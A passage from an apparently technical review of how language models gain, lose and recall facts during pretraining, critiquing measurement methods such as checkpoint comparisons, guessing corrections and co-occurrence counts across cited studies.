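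If all formats drew on one shared store of facts, a fact that had emerged in one format should be available in every other format the model can handle. The expected step is therefore the later of the step when the fact first emerges in any other format and the step when the model becomes competent in the format being tested. Suppose the location of a company's headquarters first emerges in a fill-in-the-blank sentence at step 210,000. The model has been able to handle multiple choice since step 99,000, so it should also choose the right city from a list by step 210,000.

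In 47.9% of the testable cases, it had not. The rate was 50.3% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Changing the threshold barely affected the smaller model's rate, which was 50.9% at 0.4 and 49.2% at 0.8. The larger model's rate fell to 33.5% at 0.8, where about a third of the testable cases dropped out.

Under this rule, a fact that passes one checkpoint late counts the same as a fact that never passes. The expected step also depends on the earliest success in any of five other formats, which will sometimes be due to chance. Both features could make the formats look less connected than they are.

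The exclusions, by contrast, lower the reported rate of violations. Out of 1,380 combinations of fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues left out 174 because the fact first emerged in the format under test. They left out another 175 failures because, at the expected step, the model either could no longer handle the format or no longer retrieved the fact in any other format. Counting those 175 as violations would have raised the rate from 47.9% to about 55%. Such failures also affect any count of losses, because a model that temporarily gets worse at a format will appear to lose many unrelated facts at once.

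A separate analysis makes it hard to attribute the whole result to noise. Elhelo and colleagues divided the variation in the log probability of the correct answer into parts due to the fact, the format, the combination of the two, and the wording. If the formats shared one store, the combination should contribute nothing beyond the fact and the format. In the final model, it accounted for 23% of the variation. Wording accounted for 39%, so testing each fact with a single prompt risks more error from wording than from the choice of format.

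Producing an answer is also better evidence that the model knows a fact than recognising one. In formats other than true-or-false, facts that had emerged when the model produced the answer were available by the expected step in 40% to 90% of cases, compared with 3% to 42% for facts that had emerged when the model recognised the answer. A correct multiple-choice answer is therefore weak evidence that the model could name the answer unaided. A model that stops completing one sentence correctly may still answer correctly if asked about the fact in another way.

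### Correcting for lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions add the problem of guessing. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, developed a correction for guessing when comparing models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They point out that two models guessing at random on two-option questions will show apparent losses on 25% of them, the same figure the noise model gives when p is 0.5.

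Their correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of k options at random. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). They estimate the losses due to chance by multiplying the lucky share before training by the error rate afterwards:

chance losses = [(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with losses of 10% and no gains. The lucky share before training is 20%/3, or 6.7%, and the error rate afterwards is 30%, so chance explains 2 percentage points. That leaves 8 points of adjusted losses. (Harmon and colleagues give about 6 for this example, which doesn't match their formula.)

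The formula can subtract too little for guessing. Suppose a model knows the same 60% of the answers before and after training, and guesses the rest. It gets 10% of all questions right by luck the first time and three-quarters of those wrong the second time, which makes 7.5% apparent losses. Its accuracy is 70% both times, so the formula subtracts only 3%. The remaining 4.5% looks like forgetting, although the model forgot nothing. The error arises because questions the model guessed before training are more likely than average to be ones it still has to guess afterward.

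A model's guesses can also favor one answer. If it always answers "true", its answers will never change, but if it then switches to "false", all of them will. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six finished models further on more recent web pages and counted gains and losses without correcting for chance. On news questions from before the new text, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters lost 10.2% of the true-or-false questions but only 1.6% of the multiple-choice ones. The two formats used different questions, but the gap is so large that neither figure can safely be read as the amount of knowledge lost.

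Harmon and colleagues' correction is less relevant to cloze prompts, where a random guess is almost never right. It also doesn't account for changes in a model's default answer.

### Measures that look across many checkpoints

Comparing two checkpoints misses whatever happened in between. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths and science problems, proposed two measures that use a whole series of checkpoints. The Ever Correct Score is the share of questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly. The Temporal Forgetting Score is the Ever Correct Score minus the final checkpoint's score, which gives the share of questions that an earlier checkpoint got right but the final one got wrong.

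With eight checkpoints per run, the Temporal Forgetting Score ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. By definition, the score is a share of all questions, although the abstract describes these figures as shares of the final errors. In the run with the highest score, the final model got 74.7% of the questions wrong, so 56.1% of all questions was about three-quarters of its errors.

That run used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. A model that guessed at random at each of eight checkpoints would get about 90% of the questions right at least once (1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90). Its final score would be about 25%, and its Temporal Forgetting Score about 65%. The tested model got 81.4% of the questions right at least once, with a final score of 25.3% and a Temporal Forgetting Score of 56.1%, so guessing could explain nearly all of these results.

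The number of checkpoints also affects these scores. If a model has a constant chance p of answering correctly about a fact, its chance of at least one correct answer in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at only 0.01, a model tested at 154 checkpoints, as many as Pythia has, would answer correctly at least once for 79% of such facts. The Temporal Forgetting Score would count nearly all of that 79% as forgotten, although the model never knew those facts in any useful sense.

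Still, Li and colleagues have evidence that some of the changes are real. They drew 64 answers from one model for each problem in a set of competition maths problems, either all from the final checkpoint or spread over eight checkpoints. Spreading the draws raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points. It would have made no difference if each problem's chance of success had stayed constant during training. This test concerned problem-solving after pretraining, but the same comparison would work for facts.

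### Following probabilities instead of right answers

Another approach is to track the model's probabilities instead of scoring its answers as right or wrong. This works badly if the probabilities cover all of the text. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), Liao, Xie and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 on one collection of text and then on another, tracking its perplexity on the first. Perplexity is the exponential of the average training loss and falls as predictions improve. It kept falling during the second stage, with almost no sign of forgetting.

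Liao and colleagues then selected passages about entities that were more common in the first collection than in the second. One test gave the model the 32 tokens before an entity's name and checked whether the name appeared in the next 32 tokens it produced. Another gave it a passage ending in the name and counted how many of the next 32 tokens matched the original. Both scores dropped sharply when training switched to the second collection, and they recovered slowly. The drop had not shown up in perplexity because most tokens are common words that a model learns well from either collection. However, the second test measures word-for-word memory as much as knowledge, and the entities were chosen to make forgetting easier to see.

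A continuous measure applied only to the answers is often steadier than accuracy. Heineman and colleagues defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the spread of scores between models divided by the fluctuation between checkpoints. When they replaced accuracy with the log probability of the correct answer, adjusted for its length, the ratio rose from 27.9 to 61.8 on TriviaQA and from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC Challenge.

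Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *LensLapse*, presented a tool that displays a model's predictions at successive checkpoints. They examined 38 checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model with the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". "Tokyo" was the most probable next word at only 10 of them. It first became the top prediction at step 8,000, lost that position for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000, and held it again at the end of training, at step 143,000.

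An accuracy test would record a gain, one or more losses and another gain, but the probability of "Tokyo" changed less dramatically. It was 0.030 at its lowest, at step 32,000, and still only 0.082 at the end of training. The word "the" was a competing prediction, and its probability peaked in the middle of training. When "Tokyo" falls behind "the", the model may be predicting a different kind of continuation without favoring another city. This is one prompt in a very small model, but it is a good reason to check what overtook the correct answer before calling a fact forgotten.

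Okada and colleagues also found that numerical precision adds noise unrelated to training. When they ran the final checkpoint on a server with 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, 5 of 56 top predictions changed. Those predictions came from every layer of the network, so the figure does not apply directly to final answers. Even so, researchers should test all checkpoints at the same precision.

### A protocol for separating loss from noise

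No study described so far combines all the checks that these problems call for. A better experiment on one interval of training could go as follows:

1. Ask about each fact in several wordings and in at least two formats that require the model to produce the answer. Keep the prompts and the numerical precision the same throughout. Record the top answer, and also the gap in log probability between the correct answer and its closest rival.
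2. Test ten checkpoints shortly before the interval and five shortly after it, spaced widely enough that small fluctuations have time to change.
3. Use five of the earlier checkpoints to choose the facts that the model knows, and the other five to measure how often it answers them correctly. Compare that rate with the rate after the interval. Lucky answers then cannot inflate the starting level, and a fact with a constant p should show no average decline.
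4. Call an individual fact lost only if the model answered it correctly at all five measuring checkpoints and incorrectly at all five later ones.
5. Report losses as a share of known facts and gains as a share of unknown ones, for each frequency group. Compare rare and frequent facts that started with a similar gap between the correct answer and its rival.
6. Repeat the comparison over longer intervals, and in a second run with a different seed.

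Under the noise model, the chance of five correct answers followed by five wrong ones is p⁵(1 − p)⁵, where p is the chance of a correct answer at each checkpoint. This chance is at most 1 in 1,024, when p is 0.5, compared with 1 in 4 for a single pair of checkpoints. Across PopQA's 14,000 questions, independent noise would therefore produce at most about 14 false losses on average. Correlation between neighbouring checkpoints would change that number, so the spacing between checkpoints matters.

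An alternative that takes less compute is to combine neighbouring checkpoints. Nishida and colleagues averaged the checkpoints' weights and, for tasks with a few fixed options, took a majority vote of their answers. Both methods reduced the flips on individual questions, and the vote reduced them more. For facts, a vote also has the advantage that every answer comes from a model that existed during training. But any smoothing, like the rule of five, can also erase a real loss that lasted for only a few checkpoints.

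The full protocol would require 15 tests of each fact for every wording and format. Testing one LMEnt checkpoint on PopQA takes about an hour on one processor, so the protocol would take about 15 hours for each wording. That is feasible for one interval, and it would show whether the frequent facts in LMEnt were really lost or had only changed places with a close rival.

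## Larger open models followed through training

The largest LMEnt model has 1 billion parameters and learned only from an encyclopedia. Studies of larger models, trained on trillions of tokens of mostly web text, also find that a model recalls a fact more reliably if the fact's subject and answer often appear together in the training data. They provide much less evidence about forgetting, because they mostly report average accuracy at each checkpoint and don't follow individual facts.

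### Recall in twelve languages

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B, which learned mainly from English text, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The facts cover 12 relations. About a third of the facts are about capitals and continents, and the rest include religions, native languages and the instruments musicians play.

The tests covered 121 checkpoints, taken every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000 and every 5,000 steps from there to step 400,000. By then the model had processed about 1.7 trillion tokens, roughly 60% of its full run. Each prompt gave three solved examples and then a question, and a response counted as correct if it contained the answer.

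Accuracy in English reached about 80% by step 50,000 and barely rose afterwards. Accuracy was much lower in most other languages. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off early, while Catalan, French and Spanish, which share the Latin alphabet with English, kept improving.

Liu and colleagues estimated a fact's frequency by counting the training documents that contain both the subject and the answer. They searched for names as strings, so their counts have the weaknesses that LMEnt was built to avoid. Because they also counted over the whole corpus, the count for an early checkpoint includes documents the model had not yet been trained on.

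Across all languages, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of recall was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000. It reached 0.95 at step 30,000 and was 0.93 at step 400,000. These correlations are for groups of facts with similar frequencies, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

Frequency is a much poorer guide to individual facts. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the cut-off that best separated recalled facts from the others, and predicted that the model would recall every fact at or above it. They reported accuracies of 60% to 84% for this rule and called frequency a strong predictor. But a rule that ignores frequency and makes the same prediction for every fact does almost as well. The table compares the two, using their counts after they removed facts written identically in two or more of the languages:

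| Language | Cut-off, in documents | Accuracy of the frequency rule | Accuracy of one prediction for all facts | Recalled facts below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82.2% | 81.7% | 7 of 747 |
| French | 19 | 62.4% | 60.4% | 134 of 570 |
| Spanish | 5 | 58.5% | 53.3% | 106 of 497 |
| Russian | 201 | 70.2% | 69.0% | 319 of 336 |
| Chinese | 502 | 74.6% | 73.7% | 296 of 313 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 209 of 210 |

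Frequency still makes a difference. In Russian, the model recalled 17 of the 21 facts above the cut-off (81%) but only 30% of those below it. The rule gains so little because hardly any Russian facts are above the cut-off and hardly any English facts are below theirs. Only 18 of the 914 English facts in this comparison appear in fewer than 108 documents, so the English results provide very little evidence about rare facts, which make up most of PopQA.

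In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the training batches of two OLMo models. They counted how often subjects and answers had appeared together up to each of eight checkpoints, which excluded documents the model had not yet read. They then tested whether a single linear formula could approximate how the model gets from subject to answer for all the facts in a relation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the formula consistently worked once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether that happened early or late in training. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about 4,000. How well the formula worked had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence, compared with 0.66 for mentions of the subject and 0.59 for mentions of the answer. LMEnt also found co-occurrence to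 be the best of these measures, although the OLMo result concerns averages over whole relations.

### Rare facts recalled through English

Liu and colleagues also measured each language's agreement with English, which is the number of facts the model got right in both languages divided by the number it got right in at least one. The model recalled in English nearly every fact it recalled in another language, so this measure is close to its accuracy in the other language divided by its accuracy in English. For example, if the model knows 960 facts in English and 240 of the same facts in Korean, the agreement is 25%. In Arabic, the model answered only 210 of the 1,197 questions correctly and could not recall most of the facts it recalled in English. A wrong answer in one language is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

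Some facts are recalled despite falling below the frequency cut-off, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of these exceptions to transfer from English. In Arabic, these exceptions make up all but one of the correct answers. Some may not be especially rare, since a fact could appear in 3,000 documents and still fall below the Arabic cut-off.

Many of these exceptions are about continents and religions. Languages in non-Latin scripts also benefit on facts about musical instruments and manufacturers. Languages in the Latin script benefit across more relations, including citizenship, where the answers often resemble the English ones. For example, Bulgaria is "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish.

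Much of this recall appeared early. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model answered more than 60% of these questions correctly within the first 20,000 steps, then improved slowly or not at all. Spanish improved more gradually. Ukrainian closely followed Russian, which suggests that facts also transfer between those two languages. Liu and colleagues chose only facts that the model recalled at step 400,000, so every curve ends at 100% and none can show a permanent loss.

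Liu and colleagues' evidence for transfer comes from comparing the model's internal representation of each prompt with that of its English translation. The two were more alike for the rare facts that the model recalled than for those it didn't, and the gap became clear after about 50,000 steps. By then, the model was already recalling many of these facts.

Other explanations are possible. For a relation with few possible answers, such as continent, a default guess is often right. If the recalled facts are mostly about continents, their prompts may also be closer to English because of the question's wording, regardless of what the model knows about the country. Removing the facts from the training text in one language is a better test, and *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) does this for English and Persian.

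### Which parts of the model produce the answer

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied how the same model produces its answers. Each of OLMo-7B's 32 layers has 32 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and one feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. The researchers tested 160 facts at 40 checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 200,000, and again in the finished model.

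For each predicted token, they traced back through the network and kept only the connections that contributed more than a set amount. They classified each head by where it contributed. General heads are active throughout the sentence, while answer-specific heads only help produce the answer to a particular fact. Between the first checkpoint and the finished model, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233, and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99.

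The answer-specific heads changed most. From one checkpoint to the next, a head kept this role only 48% of the time, compared with 95% for general heads. At the last checkpoint before the finished model, the set of answer-specific heads had an overlap of just 0.2 with the final set, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of equal size with that overlap share a third of their heads.

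Hakimi and colleagues describe that checkpoint as "just before the final model", but it comes from step 200,000 of about 652,000, with more than two-thirds of training still to come. Some of the turnover between neighbouring checkpoints may also be noise, because a tiny change in the weights can change the class of a head whose contribution is close to the cut-off.

The feed-forward layers looked much steadier. All 32 contributed to the answers, and most kept a general role throughout training. This steadiness may partly reflect the method. Hakimi and colleagues classified each layer as a whole, so changes among its thousands of units would not show up.

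A model can apparently keep an ability while the attention heads that support it change, so a change of heads does not mean that the model has forgotten something. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studied grammatical agreement in Pythia models, found that the most important heads often changed even after the models' behaviour had stabilised. In the 1-billion-parameter model, two heads accounted for almost all of the agreement behaviour early in training, but a third had become the most important by step 18,000. Neither study tests whether such changes make a model more likely to forget an answer.

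### Why places come before names

Hakimi and colleagues divided their ten relations into two groups. Seven are mostly about places, such as capitals and landmarks, but also include official languages and sports. In the other three, the answer is the name of a book's author, a film's director or a company's chief executive. The model first reached 80% accuracy on the place facts after 104 billion tokens, and on the name facts after 293 billion. Its answers about names also fluctuated more between checkpoints.

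By about the time the name facts reached 80%, the correct name was nearly always among the model's ten most probable answers. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty was ranking it first. They suggest that names are harder because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places, so each correct name has more alternatives.

A simpler explanation is that differences in frequency could account for much of the delay. In the text they searched, the subjects and answers in the place group appear about 92,000 times each on average, 46 times as often as those in the name group, which appear about 2,000 times. The first relation to reach 100% accuracy, official languages, also has the most frequently mentioned entities. But frequency does not predict the order perfectly, since the model had the most trouble with film directors even though the entities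 in the book relation are slightly rarer. The counts also measure how often subjects and answers appear separately, not how often they appear together. Testing the two explanations would require name and place facts with equal co-occurrence counts.

LMEnt's relation-by-relation results also show that models learn different kinds of facts at different times. Hakimi and colleagues' question set is seriously limited for studying forgetting, because they kept only facts for which the finished model gave the first token of the correct answer a probability above 75%. This excludes any fact that the model learned and then permanently forgot, so the fluctuations among names can show only temporary forgetting.

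### Knowledge that improves late in training

In *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026), Su, Wu and colleagues looked for differences in timing without counting facts in the training text. They used eight models with the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. If a question and its answer are about equally predictable to all eight, the web probably covers that knowledge fairly evenly from year to year. The researchers measured this with a variability score:

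variability = standard deviation of the eight prediction errors / their mean

Prediction error here is the average negative log probability per token of the question followed by its correct answer. They scored 16,239 multiple-choice questions from six tests of science, common sense and general knowledge, and divided them into thirds after adjusting for length. They then followed accuracy on each third through the training of six other models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters.

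Early Pythia and OLMo checkpoints scored similarly on the most and least variable questions. By the end of training, scores were higher on the most variable questions in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and test, by an average of 7.3 points on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. Over the second half of the checkpoints, accuracy grew faster on the most variable questions in 26 of the 36.

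Difficulty explains part of the gap, because dividing by the mean error gives easier questions a higher score. For example, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a score of 0.10 if the mean error is 1, but 0.05 if it is 2. The final gap fell to 3.7 points when Su and colleagues adjusted for the mean error, and to 1.4 when they also adjusted for how well the yearly models distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The advantage was most consistent on ARC and MMLU, the tests that depend most on knowledge.

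The score measures how much predictability varies, which is only indirect evidence of how often the web mentions something. In a separate analysis of OLMo-7B, Su and colleagues counted short phrases ending in each answer in a sample of the training text. They compared these counts with how much the model's preference for the correct answer grew between 83 billion and about 2.5 trillion tokens, which is most of the run. The preference tended to grow more when the phrases were rarer. Rarity was the strongest predictor of this growth, but it explained only about 2% of the variation, and the variability score added about 0.1%.

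### Correct answers without knowledge

Early in training, a model can also answer correctly without having learned the facts. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models to compare two entities, for example to say whether France or Brazil is larger. The OLMo 2 training text mentions France about 212 million times and Brazil about 67 million times, so a model that picks the name mentioned more often will wrongly choose France. But larger countries tend to be mentioned more, so this method often gives the right answer.

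At each checkpoint, Chan and colleagues tried to predict the model's choices from how often it had seen each name, the order of the names in the question, and the true values. They measured how much worse their predictions became when they left out one of these factors. In small models with 163 million parameters, trained partly on artificial comparisons, frequency mattered most at first, then order, and finally the true values. When they selected training text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early reliance on frequency became much weaker. The uneven distribution of names was therefore one cause of this reliance, at least in the small models.

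The same order appeared in OLMo 2 models trained without the artificial examples. Chan and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of comparison, each asked in both directions, such as larger and smaller. After 9 billion tokens, frequency best predicted its choices in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine questions asking for the smaller value, where picking the more familiar name is usually wrong. For country size, the true values became important after about 400 billion tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model and about 1 trillion in the 13-billion-parameter one. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned this comparison.

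Even so, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model varied widely, from 66.7% at step 2,000 to 44.3% at step 330,000 and 60.9% at the end. Counting gains and losses would show many of each, although the model never compared the countries' sizes. Asking both which country is larger and which is smaller, with the names in both orders, helps to expose such cases, because a model that knows the answer should choose Brazil as larger and France as smaller in either order.

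Conversely, a model may get a comparison wrong even when it has learned both of the relevant facts. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found that finished models of up to 32 billion parameters often chose the wrong entity even when their own estimates of the two values would have given the right answer.

### Losses hidden by the averages

None of these studies reports how many individual facts a model gained and lost between checkpoints, or how the losses depend on co-occurrence. The model could therefore be gaining and losing many facts even where the English accuracy curve is flat.

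Liu and colleagues' tests produced an answer to every question at each of the 121 checkpoints, so researchers could count the changes by frequency without further training. To study rare facts in English, they would have to test the same checkpoints on a different question set, such as PopQA.

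## Whether co-occurrence causes recall

In both the LMEnt and OLMo models, recall improves as a fact's subject and answer appear together more often. The repetition may not be the cause, because frequent facts may also be easier to guess, appear in more wordings or be tested with easier questions. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the training text or adjust for the differences they can measure.

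### Deleting the documents that name both

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took questions from TriviaQA and a similar set, Natural Questions, and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found the mentions by running an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of text.

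When a question named several entities, Kandpal and colleagues used the one that appeared most often with the answer, which can be the wrong subject. For example, one TriviaQA question asks which New York building a certain architect designed, and the answer is the Chrysler Building. New York presumably appears with the building far more often than the architect does, so the count would be a poor measure of how often the text names the designer. When they read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

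BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its pretraining data and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. These accuracy figures are now out of date, as is the paper's forecast that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions. The forecast extended a trend across model sizes when the largest models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, far fewer than Olmo 3.

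The comparison of different counts has held up better. Accuracy also rose with mentions of the subject alone and with mentions of the answer alone. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. How often the two appeared together was the count that mattered, as in LMEnt's comparison of frequency measures.

Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether questions about rare facts are just harder. People did best on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. However, these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their scores measure reading rather than memory. Models given the right paragraph showed the same pattern as the people. Questions about rare facts are therefore no harder to answer from a text, but the facts could still be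 harder to memorise.

The causal evidence comes from a deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, who trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents and sampled 100 questions from each group. They deleted every document relevant to any sampled question and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on the sampled questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The two models scored about the same on questions that had originally had few, because even the first model usually got those wrong.

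The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues say they allowed for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter run would have lowered accuracy on those questions too. Unsampled questions from the same groups would have made a better comparison. The experiment also compares training on all of the relevant documents with training on none of them. It gives good reason to think that recall of common facts depends on those documents, but can't show how much recall would fall if the number of relevant documents dropped from 10,000 to 1,000.

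### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining a model each time we want to test how its data affects it takes a lot of compute. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) instead estimated causal effects from 32 already trained BERT-type models, which fill in a blank in a sentence.

They asked whether a model favours the answer that appears most often with the subject, whatever the sentence says. In their corpus of Wikipedia and books, for example, the web browser Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. For the same subject and sentence, they measured how often a model predicted the most frequent answer (here Apple) and how often it predicted the second most frequent. They also included sentences that call for the same type of answer but express another relation, such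 as one about which company Safari "was sold to". A model that still answers "Apple" there is probably ignoring the relation.

A most frequent companion usually has a high count as well as first place. To separate the two, Elazar and colleagues divided the counts into five bands and compared companions within each band. In general, if X is the supposed cause, Y the outcome and Z the quantity to hold constant, the adjusted estimate is:

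P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The notation do(X) means that someone sets X instead of observing it. In an invented example with two bands of equal size, a model names the top companion 60% of the time and the runner-up 50% of the time in the high band, and 30% and 20% in the low band. If 80% of top companions but only 20% of runners-up are in the high band, the unadjusted rates are 54% and 26%, a gap of 28 points. The formula gives both kinds of companion the same mix of bands, which makes the rates 45% and 35% and reduces the gap to 10 points.

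The adjusted effect was 18.5 points for the standard BERT model and averaged 17.8 points across 25 BERT models trained with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Untrained models scored about zero, as would a model that always answered correctly. The effect varied by relation, from almost nothing for people's occupations to about 58 points for capitals and manufacturers. The effect was only 5.8 points in a RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues trained on the same text. That model relied more on which answers commonly appear with the sentence's wording.

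They tested this RoBERTa model at 84 checkpoints. Its accuracy fluctuated around 22%, with some checkpoints above 30% or below 10%. Its reliance on words that often co-occur with the subject stabilized after about 20 epochs, so accuracy can apparently vary widely even when this reliance is steady.

These estimates are causal only if Elazar and colleagues measured everything that affects both co-occurrence and the prediction, which no one can verify from the data. Their co-occurrence bands are also coarse. Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany, and both counts fall in the top band. The outcome they measure is the model's prediction, right or wrong, so the results are better evidence that co-occurrence affects the model's answers than that it causes correct recall.

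### When a more frequent companion wins

Co-occurrence can work against a fact. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, with the correct ones. In 38% of its errors, the model's answer shared more training documents with the subject than the correct answer did. For example, it placed the birth of Tim Mitchell in London, which shares 246 documents with his name, instead of Detroit, which shares 19. (A better-known example, in which a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada, is one that Kang and Choi made up to illustrate the idea.)

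The share of such errors reached 95% among facts whose correct answer appeared in only about 1% of the documents that named the subject. Some of this is unavoidable, since almost any plausible wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than a correct answer that hardly ever does. Still, GPT-J's wrong answers in this group appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average, so they were not random.

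The model may instead have given default answers such as London and France, which often appear with many different subjects. Kang and Choi also counted names rather than entities, so some of those 246 documents may be about a different Tim Mitchell.

They also tried answering the questions without a model, by choosing whichever candidate shared the most documents with the subject. When the candidates were limited to answers of the relevant kind, this got about 60% right, as many as GPT-J did. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned which relation holds between two names.

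An invented example shows why the raw count can mislead. Two architects were both born in Ghent, and the question asks for their birthplace:

| | Little-known architect | Famous architect |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that name the architect | 40 | 4,000 |
| Also name Ghent (correct) | 24 | 120 |
| Also name Brussels | 6 | 2,400 |
| Also name Antwerp | 2 | 480 |
| Ghent's share of the three cities' counts | 75% | 4% |
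| Ghent's share of the architect's documents | 60% | 3% |

The famous architect's birthplace should be easier to recall if raw count is what matters, because a model has five times as many chances to connect her with Ghent. If share matters instead, it should be much harder, because her name appears with Brussels, where she worked, 20 times as often as with Ghent. A model that makes good use of the words "was born in" could ignore Brussels and benefit from all 120 documents, but one that mostly learns which names go together will answer "Brussels".

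Another measure, pointwise mutual information, corrects for how common each answer is. It divides the share of the subject's documents that mention the answer by the share of all documents that mention it, then takes the logarithm. Suppose that Ghent appears in 1 of every 10,000 documents in the corpus and Brussels in 1 of every 400. Ghent is then 300 times as common in the famous architect's documents as in the whole corpus, and Brussels is 240 times as common, so Ghent scores slightly higher.

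The three measures also respond differently to changes in the text. Adding 100 documents that connect the famous architect with Brussels lowers Ghent's share but leaves its count at 120, while adding 100 that connect her with Ghent raises both. An experiment that only adds or deletes passages about the correct answer therefore can't show which measure matters.

### When a relation becomes linearly readable

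Merullo and colleagues looked for the effect of co-occurrence inside the model. When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", a middle layer represents the musician as a list of numbers, s, and the last layer represents the coming answer as another list, o. Many complicated operations connect the two. For some relations, though, a simple linear formula comes close to reproducing them:

o ≈ βWs + b

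The matrix W describes how small changes in s affect o, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The offset b comes from the same examples, and β is a scaling factor chosen for each relation, so the same formula has to work for every musician.

To test it, Merullo and colleagues used the formula to work out how to alter the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". They use "causality" to mean the share of such edits that succeed. Causality exceeded 0.9 when the average number of co-occurrences was above about 1,000 in one OLMo model, 4,000 in the other, and 2,000 in GPT-J.

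Crossing the level is different from learning the facts. The 7-billion-parameter model named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average and causality was just 44%. The reverse happened for foods and their countries of origin, where causality at one point was 65% but accuracy was only 42%. A model can evidently recall rare facts in some way that the linear formula doesn't capture.

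Merullo and colleagues tried to predict frequencies from these measurements. About 70% of their estimates of how often an answer appeared in the training text were within a factor of ten of the true count. Their predictions of co-occurrence counts were barely better than always guessing the average. Linear structure therefore helps predict how common a relation's names are, but is little help in predicting how often a particular pair appeared together. The study didn't change any training text, so it can't rule out that relations with many co-occurrences are easier to represent for other reasons.

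### Words that go together and facts that hold

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that a model can learn that two names go together without learning the fact that connects them. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for a particular animal. They then trained existing models further on one of two kinds of text. The narrative text stated each fact in ten wordings. The referencing text conveyed it indirectly, through a detail that applied only within the passage. For a real country, such a passage might say that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and that the capital of France is the green one.

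They compared how probable the correct answer was after a true statement, after its negation, and relative to another city:

comparison ratio = p(Paris | "The capital city of France is") / p(London | the same words)

negation ratio = p(Paris | "The capital city of France is") / p(Paris | "The capital city of France is not")

A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both ratios. After training on the narrative text, the models had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, so they gave the capital's name about the same probability with or without the "not". After training on the referencing text, they scored high on both.

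Question answering showed a similar split. These are the accuracies of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model:

| Test | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question (which city is famous for this animal?) | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison that uses the facts indirectly | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two facts combined | 38.8% | 92.5% |

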